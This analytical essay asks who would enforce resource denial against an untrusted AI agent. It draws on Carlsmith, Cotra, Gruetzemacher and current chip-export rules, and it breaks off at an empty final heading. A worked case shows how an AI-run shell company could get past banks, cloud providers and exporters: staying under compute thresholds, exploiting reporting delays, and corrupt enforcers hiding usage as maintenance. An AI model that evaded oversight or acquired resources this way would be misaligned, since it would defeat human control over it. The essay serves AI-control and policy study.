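# Who enforces resource denial when AI systems run the economy

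## Resource denial and why it would depend on AI enforcers

Resource denial is a proposal for containing an AI system that people do not trust and may not be able to switch off. Even if people cannot correct the system's goals or destroy every copy of it, they could still deny it what it would need to grow: computing power, electricity, money, materials, and humans or machines to act on its behalf. The proposal matters most for a superintelligent agent, an AI system that pursues goals over time and far outperforms humans at practically every kind of thinking. An older idea, "boxing", would confine such a system to a sealed computer. Resource denial limits what the agent can get from the outside economy, so it can still help after the agent has escaped.

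An *untrusted agent* is an AI system whose goals are unknown or conflict with those of the people it deals with. A *denial regime* is the set of rules, monitors and powers to refuse that keep resources from such an agent. A *control point* is a place where a resource has to pass an inspection before the agent can use it, such as a payment network, a cloud provider or a chip shipment. An *enforcer* is an AI system that does the inspecting and can allow, refuse or report what it finds.

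### What an agent needs in order to grow

Software needs hardware, and an agent that tries to run many copies of itself needs a lot of it. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) lists five "survival dependencies" of an advanced AI system: data centers, networks, autonomous robots, production, and the generation and distribution of power. He argues that a system needs all five to function at global scale, though some of them might be enough to keep it running locally or regionally. The list covers infrastructure that a government could shut off and does not include money. In a working economy, though, money buys access to everything on the list. An agent without a body can also use money to hire people to sign leases or carry crates.

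AI systems may not depend on human labour for long. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, told Rob Wiblin (2026), in *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan*, that she expects AI to beat the best human experts at any remote computer task in the early 2030s. Such systems could direct human workers to build robotic limbs for them. Within a year or two, she thinks, they could run the chip factories, do the repairs and gather the raw materials without human labour. This is one forecaster's estimate, and many economists expect much slower progress. If she is right, resource denial would work only for a limited time, because an AI agent that controlled the whole supply chain from ore to chips would not need to buy anything that others could refuse to sell.

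### Why refusal might work where shutdown fails

Capable AI systems are hard to switch off. Companies can turn off individual servers, but these systems run across many of them. As Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (September 2026) puts it, "There's no single plug to pull." If Anyone Builds It's *Can we just pull the plug?* stresses that the servers also earn money, which makes their owners slow to turn them off.

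Resource denial requires less than shutdown does. Gruetzemacher says that containing an out-of-control system does not require eradicating it; the system may survive as long as it cannot operate freely. In one of his examples, a rogue system might split its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) across many consumer devices and leave behind a small program that monitors the news and restarts the system once people relax their guard. He expects a system spread out this way to run very slowly and inefficiently. It would still exist, and nobody would have found all the pieces, but it could not do very much unless it got back into a data center.

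Gruetzemacher classifies "loss of control" incidents, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. He separates accidents from cases where an AI system deliberately works against human control, and ranks the responses to each by severity. For the deliberate cases, the mildest responses are closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. "Compute infrastructure denial" is one class more severe, along with partitioning or shutting down networks. Shutting down power and production is more severe still, and he thinks it would probably affect billions of people by disrupting medicine, food and water.

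In that scheme, denial is an emergency measure. Officials order it after something has gone wrong, keep it in place until they have verified that the threat is gone, and accept that it affects every customer of the data center or network concerned. A standing denial regime has to be more selective, because it must let honest customers through all day while refusing one. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), which draws lessons from security incidents with AI agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, describes a similar task on a smaller scale. It treats containment as "a rule that the entire system must continuously enforce" rather than a place that holds the agent, with an independent decision each time anything crosses the boundary. That standard is demanding for a single company's test environment, and in a denial regime the boundary runs through every market in which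 the agent could buy something.

### Detect, decide, refuse

Suppose an untrusted agent sets up a shell company and orders a month's use of a thousand servers. To stop it, someone has to notice the order and gather the facts about it (detect), judge whether the customer is the agent or is acting for it (decide), and withhold the servers, including when the same customer returns under another name (refuse). The enforcer makes a *false pass* when it allows an order it should have refused, and a *false block* when it turns away a legitimate customer. It could avoid every false pass by blocking everyone, but that amounts to Gruetzemacher's emergency shutdown.

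Many existing proposals would make it easier to enforce a refusal of resources. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists inspections of chip factories, caps on their output, and control mechanisms in the chips themselves. Axios describes a 2024 proposal by the Center for New American Security, a think tank, for chips that stop working without a valid "operating license". MuleSoft, owned by the software company Salesforce, already sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an agent needs to work. These measures could make a refusal effective, but someone must still decide whom to refuse. With licensed chips, whoever issues the licenses would have to make that difficult judgment.

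Of the three steps, OpenAI's current emergency procedure assigns detection to a machine and the decision to people. According to Axios, an AI monitor reads the agents' chain of thought (the working notes a model writes before acting) and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI's stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would have machines make that decision too.

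### Why people could not staff the three steps

If AI systems largely ran the economy, human enforcers would be at a disadvantage because of the volume, speed, and subtlety of what they would have to judge. This claim rests more on argument than on measurement.

The simplest reason resource denial would depend on AI enforcers is the volume of transactions. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each doubtful transaction gets through 96 in an eight-hour day, so a million doubtful transactions a day would take more than 10,000 reviewers. These numbers are only an illustration, but the imbalance is real because AI systems can generate more transactions as fast as someone adds servers, while training another reviewer takes months.

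The evidence on speed is more mixed. OpenAI says its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in July 2026. That is ample time for a person to act. But this is the company's own reconstruction after the event, and OpenAI could read those agents' reasoning. A cloud provider that gets an order from an unknown firm sees only the order and the payment, not the reasoning of any AI agent behind them.

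Automatic devices could handle some of the fast cases. Gruetzemacher cites the rule that halts stock trading in a steep decline and the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor when its readings leave the safe range. He recommends such circuit breakers mainly for accidental losses of control, which can usually be stopped by disconnecting the systems from each other. Against an adversary that adapts, he prefers deliberate steps, with more senior people authorizing each more drastic one. This approach relies on human deliberation in the cases where the opponent may act fastest, and he concedes that some losses of control could happen too fast for humans to decide how to respond.

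Subtlety is the worst of the three problems because more staff and time do not solve it. A well-planned acquisition could consist entirely of purchases that look ordinary individually. Recognition is not easy for machines either. Anthropic ran its automated monitoring ten times over 40 simulated attacks that it had designed for the test. Axios reports that half of the attacks went undetected in all ten runs, and only 8 were caught in every run. Those figures come from a report on Claude Opus 4.6. Newer monitors may well do better, but a superintelligence could also plan attacks that are harder to catch than these simulated ones.

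### Carlsmith's account of restricting an AI's options

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith addresses the general form of this difficulty in the seventh essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* In his framework, an AI system goes rogue when its best rogue option looks better to it than its best option for behaving well. People can try to prevent this by changing its motives, making good behavior more rewarding, or restricting its rogue options, as resource denial does. Carlsmith also distinguishes oversight, which notices and responds to bad behavior, from static hardening of the environment, and compares them to the guards and the bars of a prison. In this comparison, an enforcer is a guard and a chip that will not run without a license is a bar.

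He thinks the core problem is that an advanced AI system might use *superhuman strategies*. Humans could not have come up with some of these, so nobody blocks them in advance. Others are strategies that humans cannot recognize as harmful even while they are under way, so watching does not help either. He also imagines two equally skilled robbers, one trying to steal a painting from a museum and the other guarding it. The guard could have thought of any given theft, but he cannot block them all beforehand because there are so many and most look innocent until late. A list of forbidden purchases would have the same weakness, even against an agent no cleverer than the people who wrote it.

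Several further problems make this worse. One is *oversight scarcity*: a check may work perfectly well and still cost too much to run on everything. If an agent needs *k* bad actions to succeed, and overseers check a random fraction *p* of all actions, then the chance that they check none of the bad ones is

(1 − *p*)^*k*.

In Carlsmith's example, an agent needs five bad actions and overseers randomly check one action in a thousand, so the agent's chance of avoiding detection is 0.999^5, or about 99.5 percent. To cut that chance to 1 percent, the overseers would have to check about 60 percent of all actions. If the agent needed a thousand bad actions, checking one action in a thousand would catch at least one of them about 63 percent of the time. Random checks therefore work better against an agent that must collect its resources in many small purchases than against one that needs a few big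 ones. These figures assume that a checker who looks at a bad action can see that it is bad, which is doubtful if the agent uses superhuman strategies. Overseers might also check everything for an initial period, but Carlsmith answers that an agent could misbehave with only a tiny probability on each of a very large number of occasions, and so probably do nothing wrong until that period had ended.

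*Oversight latency* is the problem of a check that comes too late. An agent that needs a thousand bad actions might carry them all out within a few minutes. Or the monitor might flag the first one immediately, but the human who must confirm the flag is asleep until morning. Carlsmith also mentions cases with no safe fallback, where stopping the AI is itself dangerous, as in the middle of a war. Refusing a sale is usually harmless, but refusing power to a system that runs a city's water supply would be dangerous.

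He regards scarcity and latency as the less fundamental problems, because trusted AI labor of human quality would be cheaper and faster than people and, with enough computing power, could check a great deal very quickly. In a denial regime, AI enforcers no better than a good human inspector could therefore deal with the volume and much of the speed. But working faster would not help them recognize superhuman strategies that are too subtle for such an inspector to detect.

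Carlsmith therefore concludes that controlling the environment could in principle contain even a superintelligence, but he expects that people would need superhuman help they can trust, both to anticipate the agent's strategies and to spot them in progress. That help might come from another superintelligent agent or from many weaker, narrower or less agent-like systems, perhaps combined with human labor. Without such help, he thinks people should view any safety plan that depends on robustly restricting a superintelligence "with a lot of skepticism". Untrusted help worries him even more, because the overseers might side with the agent. He thinks partial restriction can still help, since making a takeover harder changes what the agent stands to gain by trying. He is also considerably more hopeful about restricting weaker systems, whose strategies humans might still recognize.

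Resource denial is a hard case within Carlsmith's framework. He says he is most interested in oversight close to the AI, inside the company that runs it, because there are fewer variables to control. His example of broader oversight is monitoring computing use worldwide. A denial regime would have to do that and also monitor money and freight.

Michael Vermeer and Chad Heitzenrater, of the think tank RAND, are more optimistic. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, they start from the fact that a superintelligence remains subject to the limits of computation, information theory and physics. They imagine two people exchanging a message that an AI adversary tries to intercept. As the adversary becomes more powerful, the defenders move their keys offline, shield their equipment and finally encrypt with a one-time pad, a truly random key used only once. Vermeer and Heitzenrater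 suggest that such safeguards might "deny, delay, and expose" what the adversary does. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a reply to their work, interprets them as claiming that people can harden the world sufficiently however smart the superintelligence is, though they themselves call this a hypothesis that still needs testing.

The hypothesis is plausible for some of what a denial regime does. A one-time pad works without anyone's judgment, because nobody can read the message without the key. Cryptography could similarly ensure that no chip runs without authorization, but it cannot determine whether an applicant for authorization is a hospital or a front for the agent. Physical and mathematical limits can make refusals very hard to get around and can protect the records that detection relies on, but deciding whom to refuse still takes judgment, and Carlsmith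 says superhuman help is necessary for that.

### Cotra's argument that protection from AI will require AI

Cotra also argues that enforcers could come to depend on AI, but her argument requires only that one side adopts AI and the other has to keep up, not that anyone builds superintelligence. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, she compares this to the police needing cars once criminals have them. She thinks it has already happened in software, where AI systems can find so many vulnerabilities that developers have to use AI to find and patch them fast enough. If AI also makes fraud and market manipulation subtler, faster and more frequent, auditors may need AI to oversee the markets, and she says much the same of propaganda and armed drones. She gives no figures, so her argument is best read as a prediction about an arms race. In the interview with Wiblin, she worries that governments will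 fall behind, and compares regulators to people in horse-drawn buggies overseeing firms that drive fast cars.

One weakness of the analogy is that an AI enforcer, unlike a police car, might have a stake in the outcome of the chase. In the same interview, Cotra grants that early AI systems with hostile goals would have reason to undermine the defenses people asked them to build. She is nonetheless "fundamentally fairly optimistic" about using each generation of AI to control the next, though there may be only about a year between the automation of AI research and a superintelligence that nobody can control. On her blog, she calls the resulting dependence "extremely precarious", partly because it could leave everyone relying on a single company.

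### Two meanings of "trusted"

For both Carlsmith and Cotra, the outcome depends on whether people can trust the AI that helps them. Carlsmith, following Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues, calls labor trusted if people can assume that it is not scheming to undermine their safety efforts. His standard examples of trusted labor are humans and very weak AI systems such as GPT-4, while his standard example of untrusted labor is a second copy of the system being overseen.

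People might make that assumption about an enforcer for two reasons. They may have checked its goals and found them acceptable, whatever its abilities, or they may have judged it too weak to scheme, in which case its goals hardly matter. Neither reason guarantees that the enforcer will do its job well, and even a perfectly loyal one can misjudge a shipment.

An enforcer that is too weak to scheme is probably also too weak to recognize a superhuman strategy, and its approval of a transaction becomes less reliable as the *capability gap* between it and the agent widens. An enforcer strong enough to close the gap is itself a very capable AI system, so it is safe only if somebody has verified its goals. But people turn to resource denial largely because they cannot verify the agent's goals. If they could verify the enforcer's, they might have built the agent the same way. Carlsmith similarly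 argues that restricting options can provide much of the safety for early systems, and that there should be a mature science of controlling what AI systems want by the time anyone builds a superintelligence.

Assigning another AI system to watch the enforcers does not remove the problem, because someone must then confirm that the new system is reliable. People can make the final check, but they are the same people who could not judge the transactions. Trust in the enforcers therefore has to rest on something that people can check more easily than the transactions themselves, such as whether an enforcer catches a forbidden order that its supervisors have planted, or whether two enforcers from different makers give the same verdict.

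## What enforcers would do at payments, data centers and supply chains

The shell company, here called Larkfield, would have to get past a bank and a data center to rent servers, and also past a chip exporter if it wanted its own hardware. An untrusted agent set up Larkfield in the United States, earns money through it by selling programming work online, and has hired a director who knows his employer only by email. Larkfield wants to rent a thousand servers for 30 days and later buy a hundred servers to install in a building in Malaysia. If each server holds eight Nvidia H100 chips, the rental comes to 8,000 chips, or 5.76 million chip-hours, and costs $14.4 million at an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour.

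Banks, cloud providers and exporters already check customers like Larkfield, so AI enforcers would mostly take over jobs that people and ordinary software do now. But governments designed these checks to catch money launderers, smugglers and embargoed countries. None of the rules below requires anyone to find out whether an AI agent is behind a customer.

A dishonest enforcer could approve whatever Larkfield did. How much it could let through depends on how soon signs that something was wrong would appear in an independent record, meaning one that the enforcer did not write and cannot alter.

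### Payments

A bank sees the documents Larkfield used to open its account, and the amount, date and other party for every payment in or out. It does not see what Larkfield does with the servers it pays for. An enforcer at the bank has to decide from the documents and payments whether Larkfield is who it claims to be, whether anyone involved is under sanctions, and whether the pattern of payments suggests a crime.

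Banks identify customers on the assumption that every chain of ownership ends in people. US banks must identify anyone who owns 25 percent or more of a company that opens an account, and one person who controls it. Larkfield's director can be listed as both owner and controller. His passport is real, and the only false claim is that he runs the company. The bank also has little to check his story against, because in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners to its central register.

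Sanctions screening compares names with official lists. US sanctions also cover companies in which listed parties together own at least 50 percent, so the enforcer has to check the owners too. None of this would catch a new company that nobody has listed. Once someone had identified Larkfield, a single entry on the list would make every bank under US rules refuse it. The agent would then set up another company, and enforcers would have to find that one too.

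Money-laundering monitoring has a better chance of catching Larkfield early because it tracks behavior. Typical warning signs are money that passes straight through an account and activity that does not fit the stated business. Larkfield earns money from programming and spends it on computing, as many honest software startups do. An alert enforcer might notice that Larkfield delivers the work of two hundred programmers with one employee, but that would be normal in an economy run largely by AI.

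The bank can turn down the account, hold a payment or close the account. If it only suspects a crime, its main legal duty in the United States is to file a confidential report with the Treasury. It has 30 days to file after first detecting the suspicious facts, or 60 if it cannot name a suspect, and Larkfield's rental could be over by then.

AI already does much of the sorting. By Google's own figures, published in 2023, its model for detecting money laundering found two to four times as many confirmed suspicious cases at HSBC as the previous system, while raising over 60 percent fewer alerts. People seem to make most of the final decisions. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75 percent of the firms surveyed were using AI, but only 2 percent of the uses they reported involved fully autonomous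 decisions. The survey covered all uses of AI, not just crime monitoring, and the share of fully autonomous uses may well have grown since.

This human sign-off covers only the cases that the model flags. A dishonest model could therefore shield Larkfield by giving it a low risk score. Nobody would open the file, so the model would not have to persuade a reviewer that the company was innocent.

The cloud provider and its bank would have independent records of the payments, but like Larkfield's own bank records, these would show that a software company paid for servers. The first outsiders to look at the monitoring itself might be bank examiners, who typically visit a US bank every 12 to 18 months and check samples. If Larkfield kept renting at the same rate, it would spend about $173 million in 12 months.

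Since 2025, payment networks have also begun to identify AI agents that shop for people. Mastercard announced Agent Pay in April 2025, Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol that September, and Visa followed with its Trusted Agent Protocol in October. Under Visa's scheme, an approved agent signs its requests with a cryptographic key, so a merchant can check which agent is buying. Google's scheme uses a signed "mandate" to record what the customer has allowed the agent to buy.

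A denial regime could use such credentials to refuse an agent by name. But the schemes are voluntary, and they identify only agents that present themselves as agents. Larkfield can pay its invoice by bank transfer, with its director's name on the order. It could also bypass its bank by paying in cryptocurrency from its own wallet. But the provider would have to accept the payment, and the companies that issue the main dollar-backed tokens can freeze tokens held at a particular address.

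### Data centers

A cloud provider has more evidence than a bank. It knows who signed the contract, and it can measure how hard the chips are working, how much power they draw and how much data moves between them. But it may be unable to read the data itself. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which proposes that governments guard AI chips as they guard enriched uranium, notes that the H100 chip already offers "confidential computing", which can hide a customer's work even from the machine's owner.

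Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service that Nvidia offers to owners and tenants of its data center chips, illustrates what an enforcer could measure. A small program on each server streams readings on power, temperature, utilization, errors and the links between chips to Nvidia's cloud service. The cloud service checks them for anomalies and can alert the operator by email or Slack, and people decide how to respond. Nvidia built the service to find overheating and wasted capacity. The program on each server is read-only, so it cannot stop a job.

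An enforcer might be able to infer from such readings what kind of work a customer is doing. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange results in step for weeks, while a chatbot service tends to get busier when its users are awake. Classifying workloads this way could help enforce a limit on training, but it would help much less against Larkfield. An agent running thousands of copies of itself would look like a company selling an AI service, because the computation is much the same.

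US law has only recently started to cover rented computing power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, used to advise that a company providing computing capacity was not exporting anything to its customer. Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best chips could therefore apparently rent them abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to appear regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

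BIS responded with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule, which is meant to stop buyers from getting around chip restrictions by renting from data centers in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will give certain foreign companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of peak computing power. Linked data centers count together toward the threshold, so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading one customer's work across them.

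Twelve million units is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Larkfield wants more than ten times as many. But the rule applies only if the customer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in Macau or in one of 22 listed countries, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Larkfield has an American address and no parent company, so an enforcer that applied the rule perfectly would let it through.

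A denial regime could still reuse much of this machinery. Suppliers now have to keep records of how a foreign data center checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if the data center cannot or will not provide enough information, the supplier has to resolve that "red flag" before going ahead. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns suppliers that after a refusal, they are presumed to know of a forbidden use. The law firm adds that the rule also covers a customer who trains or provides models for a company in a restricted country, even if the customer is based elsewhere.

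The rule also applies after the chips are delivered. A data center that bought its chips lawfully needs authorization if it later starts to provide the restricted access, and one that was already providing it has 90 days to get a license. A denial regime would need this feature because an agent could take over a company that was honest when it signed its contract.

One part of the rule depends on the kind of workload. It exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers. An operator has to file with BIS to use the exemption. Someone then has to be able to tell a recommender system from other work, and an AI enforcer could take on that job.

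For now, the rule requires companies to check their customers, while BIS officials review license applications case by case. The rule's legal basis is not entirely secure. WilmerHale notes that BIS itself had pressed for a new law giving it authority over remote access, and Nvidia has asked Congress to pass one.

The data center provider can decline the order or suspend the account without anyone else's help. Axios reports that an operator using MuleSoft's kill switch can halt a single request, a session, one agent or a whole company account. A suspension would not undo work that Larkfield had already finished or bring back files it had copied elsewhere.

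Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* calls for companies to report the computation used to train and run any model above 10^25 operations in total or 10^18 operations per second. Companies would start with good-faith estimates every quarter and would later have to back their reports with cryptographic proof. Overseers could rely on usage readings alone, without access to data or models.

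Larkfield might stay below both thresholds. If an H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second and the chips run at 40 percent of their peak speed, then 8,000 of them would perform

8,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 8 × 10^24 operations

in 30 days. That is slightly less than the limit on total computation. Together the chips would exceed the limit on speed, but the agent could run as many separate copies, each of them well below it. Whether the copies counted as one system would depend on how regulators wrote the standard.

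Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest something closer to an AI enforcer, though they call the idea speculative. In inspections between rival states, an AI system would examine the code and commands at a facility and report only whether it complies with an agreement. They think AI could do this better than human inspectors, who might learn or leak secrets. This secrecy is a problem for a denial regime, because if the only output is "compliant", outsiders can't tell whether the inspector is honest.

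A dishonest enforcer at a cloud provider would be in a particularly strong position because it could control the customer file and the usage log and also have the power to suspend customers. The supplier's records would not expose it, since they consist largely of what the data center told the supplier about its customers. The electricity meter would show power for a thousand busy servers, as it would for any large customer. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centers there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Such a record could reveal undeclared chips, but not who was renting them. Larkfield could probably use all of its 5.76 million chip-hours before any independent record pointed to a problem.

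### Supply chains

To get its hundred servers in Malaysia, Larkfield has to buy from a seller who knows what the goods are, where they are going and who the stated user is. The seller's enforcer must decide whether that user is genuine and whether the sale needs a license. If a license is needed, BIS can refuse to grant it. The seller can refuse the order whether or not a license is needed.

The November rule requires a license for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers likely places for diversion. Officials review these applications case by case, which is less strict than a presumption of denial, under which an official needs a good reason to approve an application. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for certain chips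 going to China and Macau. A presumption of denial would probably work better against an agent that is good at looking respectable.

Larkfield may never face that review, because buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files a monthly report. The report must list the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the type and number of chips, and the date. It is due on the first business day of the following month, so an exporter could ship the servers on the 2nd and not report them for about four weeks. The report would contain whatever Larkfield had told the exporter about its owners.

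Stricter checks also delay honest buyers. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a US firm that supplies servers in Malaysia, said customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". He also said extra safeguards are good if they weed out bad actors (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). For now, the checks only slow these purchases, but a false block would stop them.

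#### Finding out where the chips went

After chips are delivered, enforcers would need to check that they are still where the buyer said they would be. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a common smuggling method, in which a shell company legally imports chips into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says the shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000 at a time. An AI agent could use the same method to send chips to a site that nobody was watching.

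One way to catch this is to time a signal. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a signature that only it can produce. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If the reply takes *t* milliseconds, the signal has gone there and back in that time, so the chip can be no farther away than

*d* = 300 × *t* / 2 = 150*t* kilometers.

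Suppose the landmark is in Kuala Lumpur. A reply after 3 milliseconds shows that the chip is within 450 kilometers. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometers away, would need at least about 17 milliseconds to reply. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can make it seem closer only by extracting its secret key and putting it in another device nearer the landmark. Signals in real networks travel slower than light, and Hendrycks and his co-authors expect an accuracy of tens to hundreds of kilometers, which is enough to identify the country in most cases. Whoever runs the landmark is also an enforcer, since they could report a false time.

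Location checks would not stop Larkfield's rental, because the rented chips never move. They would not stop the hundred servers either if the servers stayed in the Malaysian building where Larkfield said they would be.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud providers that specialize in AI computing) outside the United States to run its own location tool, Fleet Intelligence. Martin reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will continue to inspect customers' sites after shipment. For comparison, the US government had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, though none had shipped by then, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

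The tool has several limits as an enforcer. Its daily cryptographic check that a chip is genuine and unaltered works only on Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, so it would not cover Larkfield's H100s. Nvidia first offered the location software as an option, as Wccftech reported, and said it had no kill switch. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has not disclosed any penalty for customers who fail to comply. The new requirement also does not apply to Larkfield, because it is an American company that wants the servers for its own use.

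#### What Congress is considering

In early December 2026, Congress was close to requiring some form of chip tracking. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills, none of them yet law, to the annual defense bill, which has passed every year for half a century.

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track the location or monitor the inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad. An earlier version, which a House committee passed in March, also required chip makers to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Nvidia and other companies had objected that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. Nvidia announced its own requirement a few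 days before the bills got final clearance.

According to Eastland, the AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and it includes provisions against remote access by Chinese AI firms. Lau and colleagues describe a draft that would have made the ban permanent. The Match Act would further restrict sales of chip-making tools to China. Like the November rule, these bills would restrict sales mainly according to the buyer's country.

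The Senate has separately passed a bill to pay whistleblowers who report chip smuggling. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* says that they could receive 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected, and that BIS would have to open a formal investigation of credible reports within 60 days. The House had not yet voted on the bill when the Senate passed it. If a regime relied on AI enforcers, people with a reason to report what they saw would be a valuable independent source of information. Larkfield's director might eventually become such a source if he grew curious about his employer.

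#### Proposals for records and locks

Hendrycks and his co-authors would go further than current law. Their licensing system would track the location of every high-end AI chip, and buyers with a good record could skip licenses if they reported each resale or move. Officers would visit sites and compare the chips with the declared inventory. Between visits, tamper-evident cameras would show whether the chips were still there, and satellite images could reveal undeclared data centers. Officials would also verify that owners had destroyed chips they described as obsolete, to prevent secret resales.

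They also propose building some of the refusal into the chips. A chip could shut down if it left its permitted area. Their version of the chip "operating license" is a cryptographic signature that the chip would have to renew regularly. A chip could also connect only to chips on an approved list, which would make it hard to assemble a large cluster in secret. These features are meant mainly to keep chips from terrorists and other rogue actors. They aim to reduce the number of working chips that smugglers can get, and they do not claim perfect security.

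Keep the Future Human has a similar idea for metering. A chip would get permission for a limited amount of computation and would then need new permission to continue. If the amounts were small, an authority could quickly turn a model off by withholding the next permission.

#### Energy and factories

Larkfield's building also needs electricity. A server with eight H100s draws around 10 kilowatts, so a hundred of them need about 1 megawatt plus cooling, as much as several hundred homes. A power company sees the address, the capacity requested and later the consumption. It can refuse a connection or cut one off, but a 1-megawatt customer would not stand out. A Texas law of 2025 requires new customers of 75 megawatts or more to install equipment that lets the utility cut their supply in a grid emergency, but even the thousand-server cluster would draw far less than that. A denial regime that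 covered small sites would need the power company to ask what the electricity was for and have some way to check the answer.

Chip factories are a stronger control point. If the agent tried to design its own chips, it would need a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. Under the November rule, a foundry needs a license to export advanced data center chips to any destination if the designer is neither approved nor authorized. This comes close to refusing everyone who is not on a list, so an unknown designer such as Larkfield would have to prove itself first. Few companies can make such chips, so a regime would have fewer enforcers to watch, but each would matter more. The Match Act would add an earlier control by requiring toolmakers to get US permission before servicing restricted machines in China.

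#### Who checks now, and how long a lie could last

People still make the main decisions in export control. BIS officials review licenses and carry out inspections, and Nvidia's software gives them evidence about where chips are. Transformer described BIS in 2025 as extremely short of resources, so officials would be tempted to let AI systems read the applications and monthly reports. The systems could also compare every declared owner with company registers around the world, which no human office could do at that scale. If officials then signed whatever the system recommended, the system would in effect be making the enforcement decisions.

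A dishonest enforcer would have a harder time in a supply chain than at a bank, because servers are physical objects. Customs officers, carriers and the building's owner all have records of a shipment, and an inspector can count the chips. These records would expose missing servers but not a false owner, and even a strong suspicion can take a long time to lead to a refusal. Lau and colleagues describe Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer suspected of smuggling chips to China. Commerce Department agents investigated it for months before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department did not add the company to its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies, until November 23, 2026.

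| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions screening and money-laundering monitoring | In force; AI sorts many of the alerts | Mostly bank staff |
| Credentials for AI shopping agents | Exist since 2025; voluntary | Merchants, banks and card networks |
| License for chips that serve large rentals to companies from restricted countries | In force since November 19 | BIS officials |
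| Workload classification to identify untrusted agents | Proposal | Undecided |
| Nvidia's location tool for neoclouds outside the US | Requirement announced November 30 | Nvidia, with BIS inspections |
| Legal duty to track exported AI chips | Bill close to passage | Commerce Department |
| Chips that need regular permission to run | Proposal | A future licensing authority |
| Refusal of customers who act for an untrusted AI agent | No general legal duty | Nobody |

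### Which enforcers have to be wrong

The rental can succeed only if the enforcers at Larkfield's bank and at the cloud provider both allow it. The chip exporter cannot block it, because the chips are already in the data center. The bank and the provider rely on the same company registration and director's passport, so their checks are less independent than they look.

If one provider turns Larkfield down, it can also apply to others, and it needs only one to accept. Suppose there are 20 providers and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly accepting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. Providers could prevent this by sharing their refusals, as banks in effect do when they all screen against the same sanctions list.

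A single dishonest enforcer inside a data center could also bypass the bank if its job included assigning work to servers. It could give the agent idle machines and record the time as maintenance. The bank would have no order or payment to inspect, and the agent would not need Larkfield. To detect this, someone would have to compare the work the servers had done with the work customers had paid for, using measurements the enforcer could not alter.

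The purchase in Malaysia involves more enforcers. The bank has to approve the payment, the seller has to accept the order, and someone has to connect the building to the grid. But only the seller can question Larkfield's claim to be an ordinary American company before the servers ship. If the seller accepts the claim, the exemption means no BIS official reviews the sale. Site inspections come later, when Larkfield may already have used the chips for months.

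If chips needed regular permission to run, a wrong decision would last only until the next renewal. With daily renewals, the regime could cut Larkfield off within a day of identifying it, wherever the servers were. But whoever issued the permissions would decide which chips in the system could run. An agent that corrupted that one enforcer could keep all its own chips running, and might be able to switch off everyone else's.

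## How a single enforcer can fail or be corrupted

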